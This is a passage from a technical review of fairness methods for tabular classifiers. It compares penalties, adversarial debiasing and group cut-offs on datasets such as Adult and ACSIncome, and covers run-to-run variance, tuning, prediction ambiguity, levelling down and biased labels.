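The way Han and colleagues drew that graph may exaggerate the scatter. To combine datasets, they divided each model's accuracy and gap by those of the unconstrained model. On ACSEmployment by sex, where the starting gap is only 0.6 points, a model with a gap of 1.8 points would look three times as unfair as the original. But the penalty results were scaled the same way and still formed curves, so the scaling can't fully explain the scatter. Han and colleagues also tested adversary weights only from 0.2 to 4, far below those in the 2023 comparison, so we can't tell from the benchmark how controllable the method is at higher strengths.

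### How much of the variation is chance in the test data?

Some of the spread between runs comes from the random choice of test set rather than from training. Even a fixed classifier would have a slightly different accuracy and parity gap on each test set. The table compares the spread expected from this effect, assuming a fifth of the records form the test set, with the spread Han and colleagues measured over ten runs of the unconstrained network. All figures are standard deviations in percentage points, with sex as the protected attribute.

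| Dataset | Accuracy, expected from test sample | Accuracy, measured | Parity gap, expected from test sample | Parity gap, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| ACSIncome | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| KDD Census | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 1.60 |

On Adult and ACSIncome, random variation in the test sample is enough to explain all the measured spread. It also partly explains why the parity gap looks less stable than accuracy. The gap is the difference between two shares, each estimated from only one demographic group, so it is noisier than accuracy even if the classifier is stable.

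On KDD Census, by contrast, the parity gap varied more than ten times as much as the test sample can explain, so the trained networks must have differed. These networks predict a high income for only about 3% of people, and a small shift in their scores can add or remove a large fraction of those predictions.

### The order of the records

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, used the same data split in every run to remove variation due to the choice of test data. They trained small networks without debiasing on ACSIncome, ACSEmployment and a set of face photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. In 50 runs they varied the starting parameters and kept the order of the records fixed, and in another 50 they did the reverse.

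On ACSIncome, runs that shared a data order had parity gaps that rose and fell together from one pass through the data to the next, with an average correlation of 0.96. Runs that shared only their starting parameters had a correlation of 0.03. So the order of the training records causes nearly all of the variation.

The most recent training records have the greatest effect on fairness scores. When Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 saved networks with different training histories on the same sequence of batches, the networks' fairness scores moved close together within a single pass. The main measure was average odds, the average difference between the groups' error rates. It behaved much like the parity gap in the correlation test. The share of people whose prediction changed at some point was almost twice as large among high-earning women, the smallest of the four combinations of sex and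 income, as in any other group.

This probably explains why the stopping rule in *FFB* works. By the end of training, the learning rate is a thousandth of its starting value, so the last few batches can barely change the network's weights. Ganesh and colleagues trained at a rate of 0.001, a hundred times the benchmark's final rate.

Someone could also manipulate a fairness result by reordering the training data, without changing any records. Ganesh and colleagues gave trained networks one more pass through the data, arranged so that the last batches held equal numbers of high- and low-earning women. This improved average odds about as much as established debiasing methods did. When those batches instead held three low-earning women for every high-earning one, average odds became worse than before the extra pass, even for models trained with a debiasing method. Overall accuracy changed little.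 Two researchers could therefore use the same method and data and report nearly the same accuracy but very different fairness.

This kind of spread can be estimated from a single training run. Ganesh and colleagues found that the fairness scores from passes 100 to 300 of one run had almost the same distribution as the final scores from 200 separate runs. Anyone training a model can save it after each pass and measure the gap, which they estimate takes a fiftieth of the computation of 50 separate runs. However, this doesn't capture the variation between data splits, and they tested it mainly on models without debiasing. None of the three debiasing methods they included was adversarial, so an adversarial model may need separate runs.

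### The range of adversarial results on Adult

For adversarial debiasing, the settings add much more variation. Begley and colleagues trained Zhang and colleagues' method on Adult with 32 combinations of network depth (for both networks), classifier learning rate, training length and number of adversary updates per classifier update. They also varied the fairness weight and repeated each combination five times. The table shows the number of outcomes with a parity gap below 10 points for the original method and for Begley and colleagues' version, which trains only a correction to a finished model.

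| Remaining parity gap | Original adversarial method | Correction to a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 points | 550 | 423 |
| 2.5 to 5 points | 281 | 201 |
| 1 to 2.5 points | 168 | 146 |
| Below 1 point | 183 | 103 |

Only 15% of the original method's models in this table had a parity gap below 1 point, and accuracy varied widely even between models with similar gaps. But its best models were about as good as those of very different methods. The next table gives the highest test accuracy, in per cent, among models that met each limit on the parity gap. The constraint method solves a series of reweighted classification problems, and the post-processing method adjusts the scores separately for each sex.

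| Largest gap allowed | Adversary | Constraint method | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 84.65 | 84.71 | 84.69 |
| 4 points | 83.58 | 83.82 | 83.67 |
| 1 point | 83.15 | 83.29 | 83.30 |

The three methods are never more than 0.24 points apart, so the choice of method barely affects the best result on Adult given enough attempts. However, it makes a large difference to the result a user can expect from one attempt.

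Choosing the best test result also favours an unstable method. The best of 100 equally good models will look about 0.75 points better than average if their measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and 2.5 points better if the standard deviation is 1 point. The adversarial method is therefore probably slightly less accurate than the near-tie in the table suggests.

### A study that found little variation

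Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, found more stable results when they ran 21 versions of 15 debiasing methods on ten random splits of Adult, each with two thirds of the records for training. Most methods had similar accuracy and fairness on every split, with few outliers.

This doesn't contradict the other studies, because Islam and colleagues ran a narrower test. They kept each method's settings fixed and changed only the data, while Begley and colleagues deliberately varied the settings. Many of the methods also trained a logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. Training ends close to that point whatever the order of the records, so record order, the most important source of variation for neural networks, has little effect.

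Their main adversarial method, by Zhang and colleagues, aimed for equalized odds rather than parity. They also tested LAFTR with parity as the goal, and LAFTR was also the steadiest method in *FFB*. The two studies therefore agree where they overlap, and the instability seems more typical of adversaries that take the classifier's output as input.

Islam and colleagues' ranking of methods is less reliable than their finding about stability. They conclude that post-processing balances accuracy and fairness worse than the alternatives, with accuracy 2% to 5% lower on average. On Adult, the post-processing method they used for parity was 76% accurate, compared with 84% for the unconstrained model. But its precision and recall imply that it predicted a high income for about 37% of people, compared with about 19% for the unconstrained model. Only about a quarter of people in Adult have high incomes,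 so predicting a high income for this many lowers accuracy even without a parity requirement. The better-chosen cut-offs in the FairBayes test gave 83.2% accuracy with almost no parity gap.

### What happens when the settings change

*FFB* gave every method the same network, batch size and learning rate, but these settings may happen to suit one method better than the others. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the benchmark's code. On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, it used seven combinations of batch size (128 to 4,096), learning rate (0.001 to 0.1) and network (one to four hidden layers), and three fairness weights for each method.

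No method did best in every setting. HSIC did best in the original setting, as Han and colleagues had reported, but the mean-score and mutual-information penalties matched or beat it in others. When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best models from all the settings and seeds, all three penalties had excellent trade-offs on Adult. HSIC's overall win in the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it is a better penalty.

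HSIC also performed worse on two small datasets, one of criminal records and one of German bank customers, where each batch had only 32 people. Pairwise comparisons among so few people give a poor estimate of dependence. Most of the benchmark's datasets are large and were processed in large batches, so the combined results don't show this weakness.

The ranking changed most on Adult with a batch size of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.1. Most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, while the two adversarial methods scored well on fairness. The high learning rate is a more likely cause than the large batch, because the other settings included batches of 4,096 at a rate of 0.01. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that such settings matter when training must be fast, for example on a device with little computing power.

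This is a limited exception to the penalties' advantage. The good fairness scores could come partly from classifiers that select almost nobody, and anyone who can lower the learning rate has little reason to use a setting in which most methods fail.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that most methods are competitive once tuned. Their results on Adult support this for the three penalties, but they don't list either adversarial method among the best there. They tried only adversary weights of 0.2, 1 and 1.8, which may have been too narrow a search, since Begley and colleagues found very good adversarial models on the same dataset. The results for the tuned penalties also come from their best-performing seeds, so the comparison shows what each method can achieve rather than how it usually performs.

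LAFTR was usually weak but did well on the criminal-records dataset, which Ganesh and colleagues attribute to that dataset having the fewest input features. This explanation doesn't fit the benchmark's own description, which lists 405 features for the criminal-records dataset and 101 for Adult.

### Run times and changed predictions

If several methods have similar trade-offs, the choice between them could depend on other differences. Ganesh and colleagues compared run times and ambiguity, which is the share of people for whom at least one model in a set of similarly accurate models disagrees with the others. All the results below use the default settings, with race as the protected attribute and run times in minutes and seconds.

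| Method | Time, Adult | Time, KDD Census | Time, ACSIncome | Changed, Adult | Changed, KDD Census | Changed, ACSIncome | Changed, ACSEmployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1:40 | 6:45 | 7:10 | 17% | 4% | 26% | 14% |
| Mean-score gap | 1:40 | 6:50 | 7:10 | 30% | 6% | 35% | 20% |
| HSIC | 2:00 | 10:05 | 9:50 | 28% | 5% | 38% | 26% |
| Mutual information | 2:00 | 9:50 | 10:00 | 34% | 4% | 75% | 49% |
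| LAFTR | 1:50 | 10:00 | 9:30 | 32% | 6% | 32% | 20% |
| Adversary on output | 1:40 | 6:50 | 7:50 | 47% | 9% | 49% | 37% |

The mean-score penalty and the output-reading adversary take only slightly longer than ordinary training. HSIC takes 20% to 50% longer on these three datasets. Its pairwise comparisons may not be the reason, since a penalty for equality of opportunity, which needs only simple averages, took 10:40 on KDD Census. These differences may come more from the code than from the methods. In the FairBayes comparison, which used a different program, the adversary took about 60% longer than a penalty.

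The number of runs matters more than the time each one takes. Testing every combination of seven settings, 14 fairness weights and ten seeds means training 980 models. At these speeds, that would take 27 hours on Adult and almost five days on ACSIncome for the mean-score penalty. An adversary whose effect varies unpredictably with its weight would probably require even more runs.

Changes in individual predictions matter more to the people concerned. On Adult, 17% of people are classified as high-income by some unconstrained models but not by others, although the models are about equally accurate. This rises to 30% with the mean-score penalty and 47% with the adversary. So for nearly half the people, the prediction could depend on which of several similar adversarial models an organisation happened to keep. On KDD Census the adversary's figure is only 9%, but that is more than the share of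 people with a high income.

A penalty doesn't always do better than adversarial training. On ACSIncome, the mutual-information penalty changed the predictions of 75% of people, far more than adversarial training did. On other datasets it changed very few, so Ganesh and colleagues describe it as extreme in both directions.

Some of the increase over unconstrained training may be intended. Each debiasing method used three fairness weights, and a larger weight is meant to change some predictions. If the sets of similar models include models trained with all three weights, the figures combine these intended changes with random ones. This could make every debiasing method look more arbitrary than the unconstrained model, but it affects comparisons between the methods less because they all used three weights. Ambiguity also rises with the number of models in the set, so the percentages are only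 comparable within one study.

### Training once and choosing the balance later

Training a separate model for every fairness weight is slow and gives each point on the trade-off curve its own random error. Several recent methods train one model and let the user choose the balance between accuracy and fairness afterwards.

*You Only Debias Once*, in which Han and colleagues blend an accurate set of parameters with a fairer one, reduces the time needed to train for many levels of fairness. For ACSEmployment, the paper lists 3.53 seconds to train an ordinary model and 4.25 seconds to train the blended one, though the paper's summary swaps these numbers. Covering 100 levels of fairness would therefore take 353 seconds with separate models and 4.25 seconds with the blended one. These times are probably for a single pass through the data, because full training in the benchmark takes several minutes,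 but the ratio would be similar. The blended model needs twice as much memory during training.

To keep the two sets of parameters from becoming copies of each other, training also penalises the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is zero when they are at right angles. Han and colleagues found the best results when the fairer set had a penalty weight of 1. With a weight of 5, the error rate was higher than at any point on the curve for a weight of 1.

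That limits how much fairness the user can choose. At weights up to 1, the same penalty left most of the parity gap on Adult in the 2023 comparison, so even the fairest blend may still give very unequal decisions. The curve is smoother than one made from separate models, but this doesn't make it more repeatable. All its points come from one training run, so an unlucky run can shift the whole curve.

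Group cut-offs such as those of FairBayes also let the user choose the balance between accuracy and parity after training. Sakata and Fukuchi (June 2026) improve on this by changing the model that produces the scores. They prove that the accuracy regained by relaxing parity depends on the people whose predictions change. In the 300-person example from the section on unavoidable cost, the men's cut-off was 0.635 under full parity. A man with a 63% chance of a high income is therefore predicted not to have one, and changing his prediction back to yes gains 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26 correct predictions on average. If many men are just below the cut-off, relaxing parity slightly regains a lot of accuracy. Their training therefore moves scores towards the full-parity cut-offs, with a second loss to keep the predictions accurate.

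Sakata and Fukuchi compared their method with YOTO (You Only Train Once), which gives the network the desired balance as an extra input, and with two methods that need retraining for every balance. They measured the area that each trade-off curve covers. They also measured how far a method's worst points fall short, where lower is better. On this second measure, their method scored 0.251 on Adult and FairBayes 0.253, compared with 0.431 for YOTO and 0.351 and 0.480 for the two that retrain. Retraining for every balance therefore gave worse results on this measure than either of the two best methods. The scores are averages over five runs, and the two best are effectively tied, so the simpler FairBayes is as good a choice on Adult. Unlike the blended network, both of these methods need each person's protected attribute.

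### What a sound comparison must report

A comparison of fairness penalties and adversarial training should give both methods the same number of tuning attempts. Each method should have its own range of fairness weights, wide enough to produce both small and large demographic parity gaps. Researchers should choose the settings on separate validation records, use the test records only once, and report how many settings and seeds they tried.

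Methods whose results vary more need more repeated runs. In the FairBayes comparison, the standard deviation of the parity gap was 1.9 points for the penalty and 8.5 for the adversary. Estimating the average gap with a standard error of 1 point would therefore take about 4 runs of the penalty and 72 of the adversary. Ten runs of each would leave the adversary's average much less certain than the penalty's. The spread matters as much as the average because most organisations will use only one model.

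It also helps to test every method on the same data splits and compare the results split by split. Much of the chance variation from the test data then affects the compared methods equally and cancels out. On Adult, the test data accounts for most of a stable method's variation. Repeated runs on one fixed split can measure the variation that comes from training.

For every point on the trade-off curve, the report should give accuracy, the parity gap at the cut-off people will actually face, the distribution gap, and the share of each group with a favourable prediction. Those shares show whether a classifier has reached parity by selecting almost nobody. The same graph should include results for the unconstrained model and for group cut-offs, using the same data and network. The report should also state how many people's predictions change between runs with the same fairness weight, so that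 readers can distinguish deliberate changes from random ones.

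## What does the accuracy figure leave out?

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded labels, whether or not those labels are right. It doesn't show which people get the wrong predictions, so two models with the same accuracy and the same parity gap can affect people very differently.

### Equal selection, unequal chances for high earners

The true-positive rate is the share of people with a recorded high income whom the model predicts to have one. Demographic parity doesn't require this rate to be equal across groups, and closing the parity gap can make the groups' rates differ more. When Liu and colleagues used the mean-score penalty to nearly close the parity gap by sex on Adult, the gap in true-positive rates rose from 8.43 to 20.15 points.

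For example, suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have high incomes, which is close to the base rates in the Adult dataset.

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners with a yes | 20 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Low earners with a yes | 5 of 70 | 1 of 70 | 1 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Everyone with a yes | 25 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| True-positive rate | 67% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

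The parity gap falls from 18 points to zero, and accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The gap in true-positive rates grows from 7 points to 20 and reverses, so a high-earning woman is now more likely to get a yes than a high-earning man. Each group gets 16 yeses, which is more than enough for the 10 high-earning women but too few for the 30 high-earning men. Even if all 16 men selected were high earners, the classifier would miss the other 14.

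In general,

True-positive rate = share of the group with a yes × precision / base rate

where precision is the share of yes predictions that are right. Under parity, the first factor is the same for both groups. With Adult's base rates of 31.2% and 11.4%, the true-positive rates can then be equal only if precision is 2.7 times as high for men as for women. In the example, equal rates would mean giving a yes to only five high-earning women and to 11 low-earning ones.

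The next table gives the gap in true-positive rates, in points, for each penalty that Liu and colleagues tested. Some of the figures come from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Model | Adult, sex | Adult, race | ACSIncome, sex | ACSIncome, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 8.43 | 9.25 | 2.13 | 7.42 |
| Mean-score gap | 20.15 | 2.16 | 5.37 | 4.53 |
| MMD | 17.53 | 3.33 | 4.91 | 4.01 |
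| HSIC | 18.47 | 2.11 | 4.95 | 2.77 |
| Mutual information | 12.45 | 0.86 | 4.54 | 4.25 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 2.27 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 1.35 |

Four of the five penalties widened the gap by sex on both datasets, but all five narrowed it by race. The paper doesn't report which group had the higher rate, but a likely explanation is that the unconstrained model identifies a smaller share of high earners in the lower-income group. Moving towards parity raises that group's rate and lowers the other's, so the gap first closes and then reopens in the other direction. On Adult, base rates differ more by sex than by race, so parity by sex requires a bigger shift and is more likely to overshoot. On ACSIncome, the starting gap by sex was only about 2 points, so almost any shift could overshoot.

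The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty left small gaps of both kinds between men and women on Adult. By the formula above, the model's yes predictions were then probably right at least twice as often for men as for women. That would be a serious flaw if the labels are correct, but less serious if many women are wrongly labeled low-income.

### Who gets the extra yeses and the extra errors

In the 200-person example, nine more women and nine fewer men get a yes. Wrong predictions rise from 5 to 12 among women and from 15 to 16 among men. The 4-point drop in overall accuracy is the average of a 7-point drop for women and a 1-point drop for men. Most of the extra errors among women are low earners who get a yes, while those among men are high earners who get a no.

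Demographic parity doesn't determine whose predictions change. A classifier can satisfy it by selecting 25% of each group, 16% of each group, or nobody. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) ran Fairlearn's introductory example on Adult with deeper decision trees. The method, which treats parity as a constraint, raised women's selection rate and lowered men's. The covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues did the same. The nearly collapsed adversarial model in the 2023 comparison probably removed most positive predictions for both sexes.

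Both groups' rates usually move because changing uncertain predictions in both groups loses less accuracy than changing them in only one, as the 300-person example in the section on unavoidable cost showed.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call it "levelling down" when a method makes one group worse off without helping another. The term comes from an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that justice depends only on equality. On that view, abolishing public housing would be better than distributing it unequally, even though nobody gains. Their machine-learning example is a lung-cancer screening program that misses more future cases among Black patients than white ones. The gap could be narrowed by flagging more Black patients, which would find some of the missed cases, or by flagging fewer white patients, which would miss more cancers.

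They consider several replies. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can reject levelling down without giving up equality as a goal. Levelling down can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage that others can't share. For example, most colleges could not afford to fund women's sports at the level of their most prestigious men's teams, so equal funding may require cuts to the men's teams. Levelling down can also serve as a temporary protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing any marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry.

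Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that these replies rarely justify levelling down in machine learning, partly because developers seldom make such a case and partly because a classifier usually has no fixed number of positive decisions to give out. The second reason depends on how the classifier is used. If a college has 500 places, admitting more women means admitting fewer men. But if a lender can lend to everyone who qualifies, turning down more men doesn't help any women. The Adult task sets no limit on the number of positive decisions, so we can't tell from it which situation applies.

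As an alternative, they propose requiring a minimum selection rate for every group. On Adult, raising this minimum first increased women's rate to match men's, without lowering men's, and then increased both together. This approach lost more accuracy than ordinary parity. They measured these effects on the training records to avoid noise in the graphs, so we don't know how closely the rates would match for new people.

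A method can also reach parity by raising both groups' rates without any such rule. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, describe an earlier study of US mortgage applications that one of them co-wrote. A constraint method reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 points to 1.5. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for everyone else. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall, but by almost 15 for Black applicants and 2 for others. However, the labels record lenders' past decisions rather than defaults, so approving someone whom a lender turned down counts as an error even if that person would have repaid the loan.

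### Smaller gaps at the same accuracy

Errors can also shift between groups without increasing in number. In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) searched for models that were fairer than the best ordinary network and at least as accurate. They trained 96 ordinary networks with different settings, then 960 with an adversary and 960 with a penalty on the ratios between groups' predicted rates. The groups were combinations of race, sex and nationality. The table shows the selected models' results on the Adult test set, with parity gaps in points.

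| Model | Accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 85.4% | 18.4 | 10.1 |
| Penalty, all settings tuned | 85.4% | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Adversary, all settings tuned | 85.6% | 14.9 | 7.6 |
| Adversary, only the fairness weight tuned | 85.2% | 12.0 | 7.1 |

They give two reasons why a network may be made somewhat fairer without losing accuracy. A flexible network can memorise chance patterns in its training records, and a fairness term limits this, as other restrictions on the network do. Also, many networks make about the same number of errors but on different people, so a developer can choose the fairest of them.

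The evidence that fair networks memorise less comes from COMPAS, a small dataset of criminal records on which unconstrained networks often overfit. As the networks grew, the unconstrained ones became more accurate than the fair ones on the training data but remained less accurate on the test data. On Adult, unconstrained networks overfitted less, and fewer fair models matched their accuracy.

The adversary's 0.2-point accuracy gain on Adult is a net gain of only about 33 people classified correctly out of 16,281, and the adversarial model was chosen from ten times as many candidates as the unconstrained network. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the gap by sex can be cut by a fifth without losing accuracy than that cutting it improves accuracy. Getting this result also took a lot of tuning. When the search varied only the fairness weight, no model on Adult was both fairer and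 at least as accurate on the validation data.

### What if the labels are wrong?

So far, the accuracy cost has meant lost agreement with the recorded labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that this overstates the loss when the labels themselves are biased. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified for a job, but past managers recorded only 20 of the women as qualified. A classifier that reproduces the records is 100% accurate against them but right about only 95% of people. A classifier that selects all 60 qualified people satisfies parity and is right about everyone, but it scores only 95% against the records, so measured accuracy falls by 5 points even though true accuracy rises by 5.

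Cooper, Abrams and Na (2021) raise a similar objection to the trade-off in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*. They argue that if accuracy is agreement with labels that contain past unfairness, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a trade-off between fairness and unfairness, which is tautological.

Besides biased labels, Wick and colleagues assume that the correct labels would be favourable at the same rate in both groups, which they call the "we're all equal" assumption. If so, a classifier with unequal selection rates must be wrong about some people in at least one group. Equal rates don't guarantee accuracy, though, since random guesses also satisfy parity.

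The correct labels are usually unknown, so Wick and colleagues tested the idea on data where they controlled the bias. Some of the data were simulated. For the rest, they treated the COMPAS labels as correct and added bias against one group. They trained several classifiers on the biased labels, including one with a penalty on the squared mean-score gap, and compared their F1 scores. The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than the unconstrained one against the biased labels, but they scored better against the correct labels, and their lead grew as the bias increased. When the groups' correct labels differed on average, the fairer classifiers scored worse at low levels of added bias and better only once the bias was large enough.

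In another experiment, selection bias left too few favourable labels for one group in the training data. The ordinary fairness penalty then overcorrected and favoured that group on new data. Calculating the penalty on a separate, representative set of unlabelled records avoided this problem.

According to the decision notice from NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, reviewers found the ideas unusually interesting but the experiments lacking. Later work has found the same pattern with labels that were not simulated. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, uses a dataset on school performance that has both a biased and an unbiased label. Models trained on the biased labels lost accuracy against those labels as they became fairer, but gained accuracy against the unbiased ones. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did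 worse on the unbiased labels.

These results don't extend to every fairness method or every kind of bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) repeated the analysis by Wick and colleagues and found that reweighting the training data corrected selection bias but not label bias. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied a model in which some members of one group wrongly receive an unfavourable label at random. They proved that requiring equal true-positive rates can recover the best classifier under certain conditions, but that demographic parity is inadequate.

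Equal true-positive rates help because the label errors are random. The women who keep their favourable label are a random sample of the women who deserve one, so the best classifier finds the same share of them as of the men. On Adult by sex, the mean-score penalty left a 20-point gap in true-positive rates, so it would not have recovered the best classifier even if women's labels were biased in this way. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty came closer. Its precision for women was probably low, as we would expect if many women who deserved a high-income label didn't have one.

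### Arrests and reoffending

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply the label argument to criminal justice. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the available labels record only whether police arrested that person again. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people are 12.5% of illegal drug users in the US but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. A model can therefore get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime.

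Researchers trained a range of models on COMPAS data, from the most accurate to one that predicted high risk for almost equal shares of each group. Between these two models, accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black people and 4.51% for everyone else. The researchers argue that this isn't a real loss to society, because correcting for biased arrests should bring predictions closer to actual reoffending.

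That is plausible, but they could not measure it, because nobody has a full record of who reoffends. The argument supports a correction about as large as the bias in arrests, and exact parity could be a larger one. Their error counts don't settle the question either. They report that false positives among Black people rose from 107 to 250 while false negatives fell almost to zero, but they explain these terms in a way that conflicts with their own definitions, so it's unclear which kind of mistake became more common.

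### Does the argument apply to income?

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that a possibly biased agent assigned the recorded labels while otherwise trying to be accurate. That assumption fits a manager rating job applicants, but nobody rated the people in Adult. Their labels record whether they earn more than $50,000, and are correct apart from reporting errors. If an employer pays a woman $45,000 for work that would earn a man $55,000, the label still correctly places her income below $50,000.

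Whether the income label is biased depends on its use. A lender who wants to know what someone can afford to repay needs the actual income, even if discrimination lowered it. Wrongly predicting a high income could lead to a loan the borrower can't repay, so the lost accuracy matters. But if an employer uses income as a stand-in for skill, unfair pay makes the label a worse measure of skill for women than for men. The argument by Wick and colleagues applies in that case, at least in part.

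Even then, the "we're all equal" assumption requires a very large correction on Adult. For women to have the same base rate as men, 22% of the women with a low-income label would need a high-income one. We can roughly estimate the income rise this implies using the simple model that moved the $50,000 cut-off earlier, matched to the 1994 median. Raising every woman's income by 10% increases the share of women above $50,000 from 11.4% to about 13.6%. Reaching the men's share would take a rise of about 90%.

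Unequal pay for the same work would therefore have to be enormous to explain the whole difference in base rates. Discrimination can also limit women's access to promotions, full-time hours and better-paid occupations, which a uniform 10% rise doesn't capture. Those effects appear in the features too, so correcting only the labels would leave some of them in place. Working out how much of the difference is unfair requires evidence about the labour market that the Adult file doesn't contain.

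A smaller correction could still reduce the accuracy loss, because the first predictions to change are close to the cut-off. In the 300-person example, the first women to get a yes had a 45% chance of a recorded high income. A yes for them would be right more often than wrong if fair pay would have put just over 9% of the low earners among them above $50,000. For the last women to get a yes, whose chance was 25%, that share would have to be more than a third. Closing the first part of the parity gap could therefore maintain or even improve accuracy against fair labels, while closing the last part still reduces it.

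Researchers could test this on Ding and colleagues' reconstruction of Adult, which includes each person's actual income. They could raise women's incomes by several assumed amounts, relabel everyone, and measure each method's accuracy against both the original and the adjusted labels. This would show how large the effect of discrimination on pay must be before parity no longer reduces accuracy.
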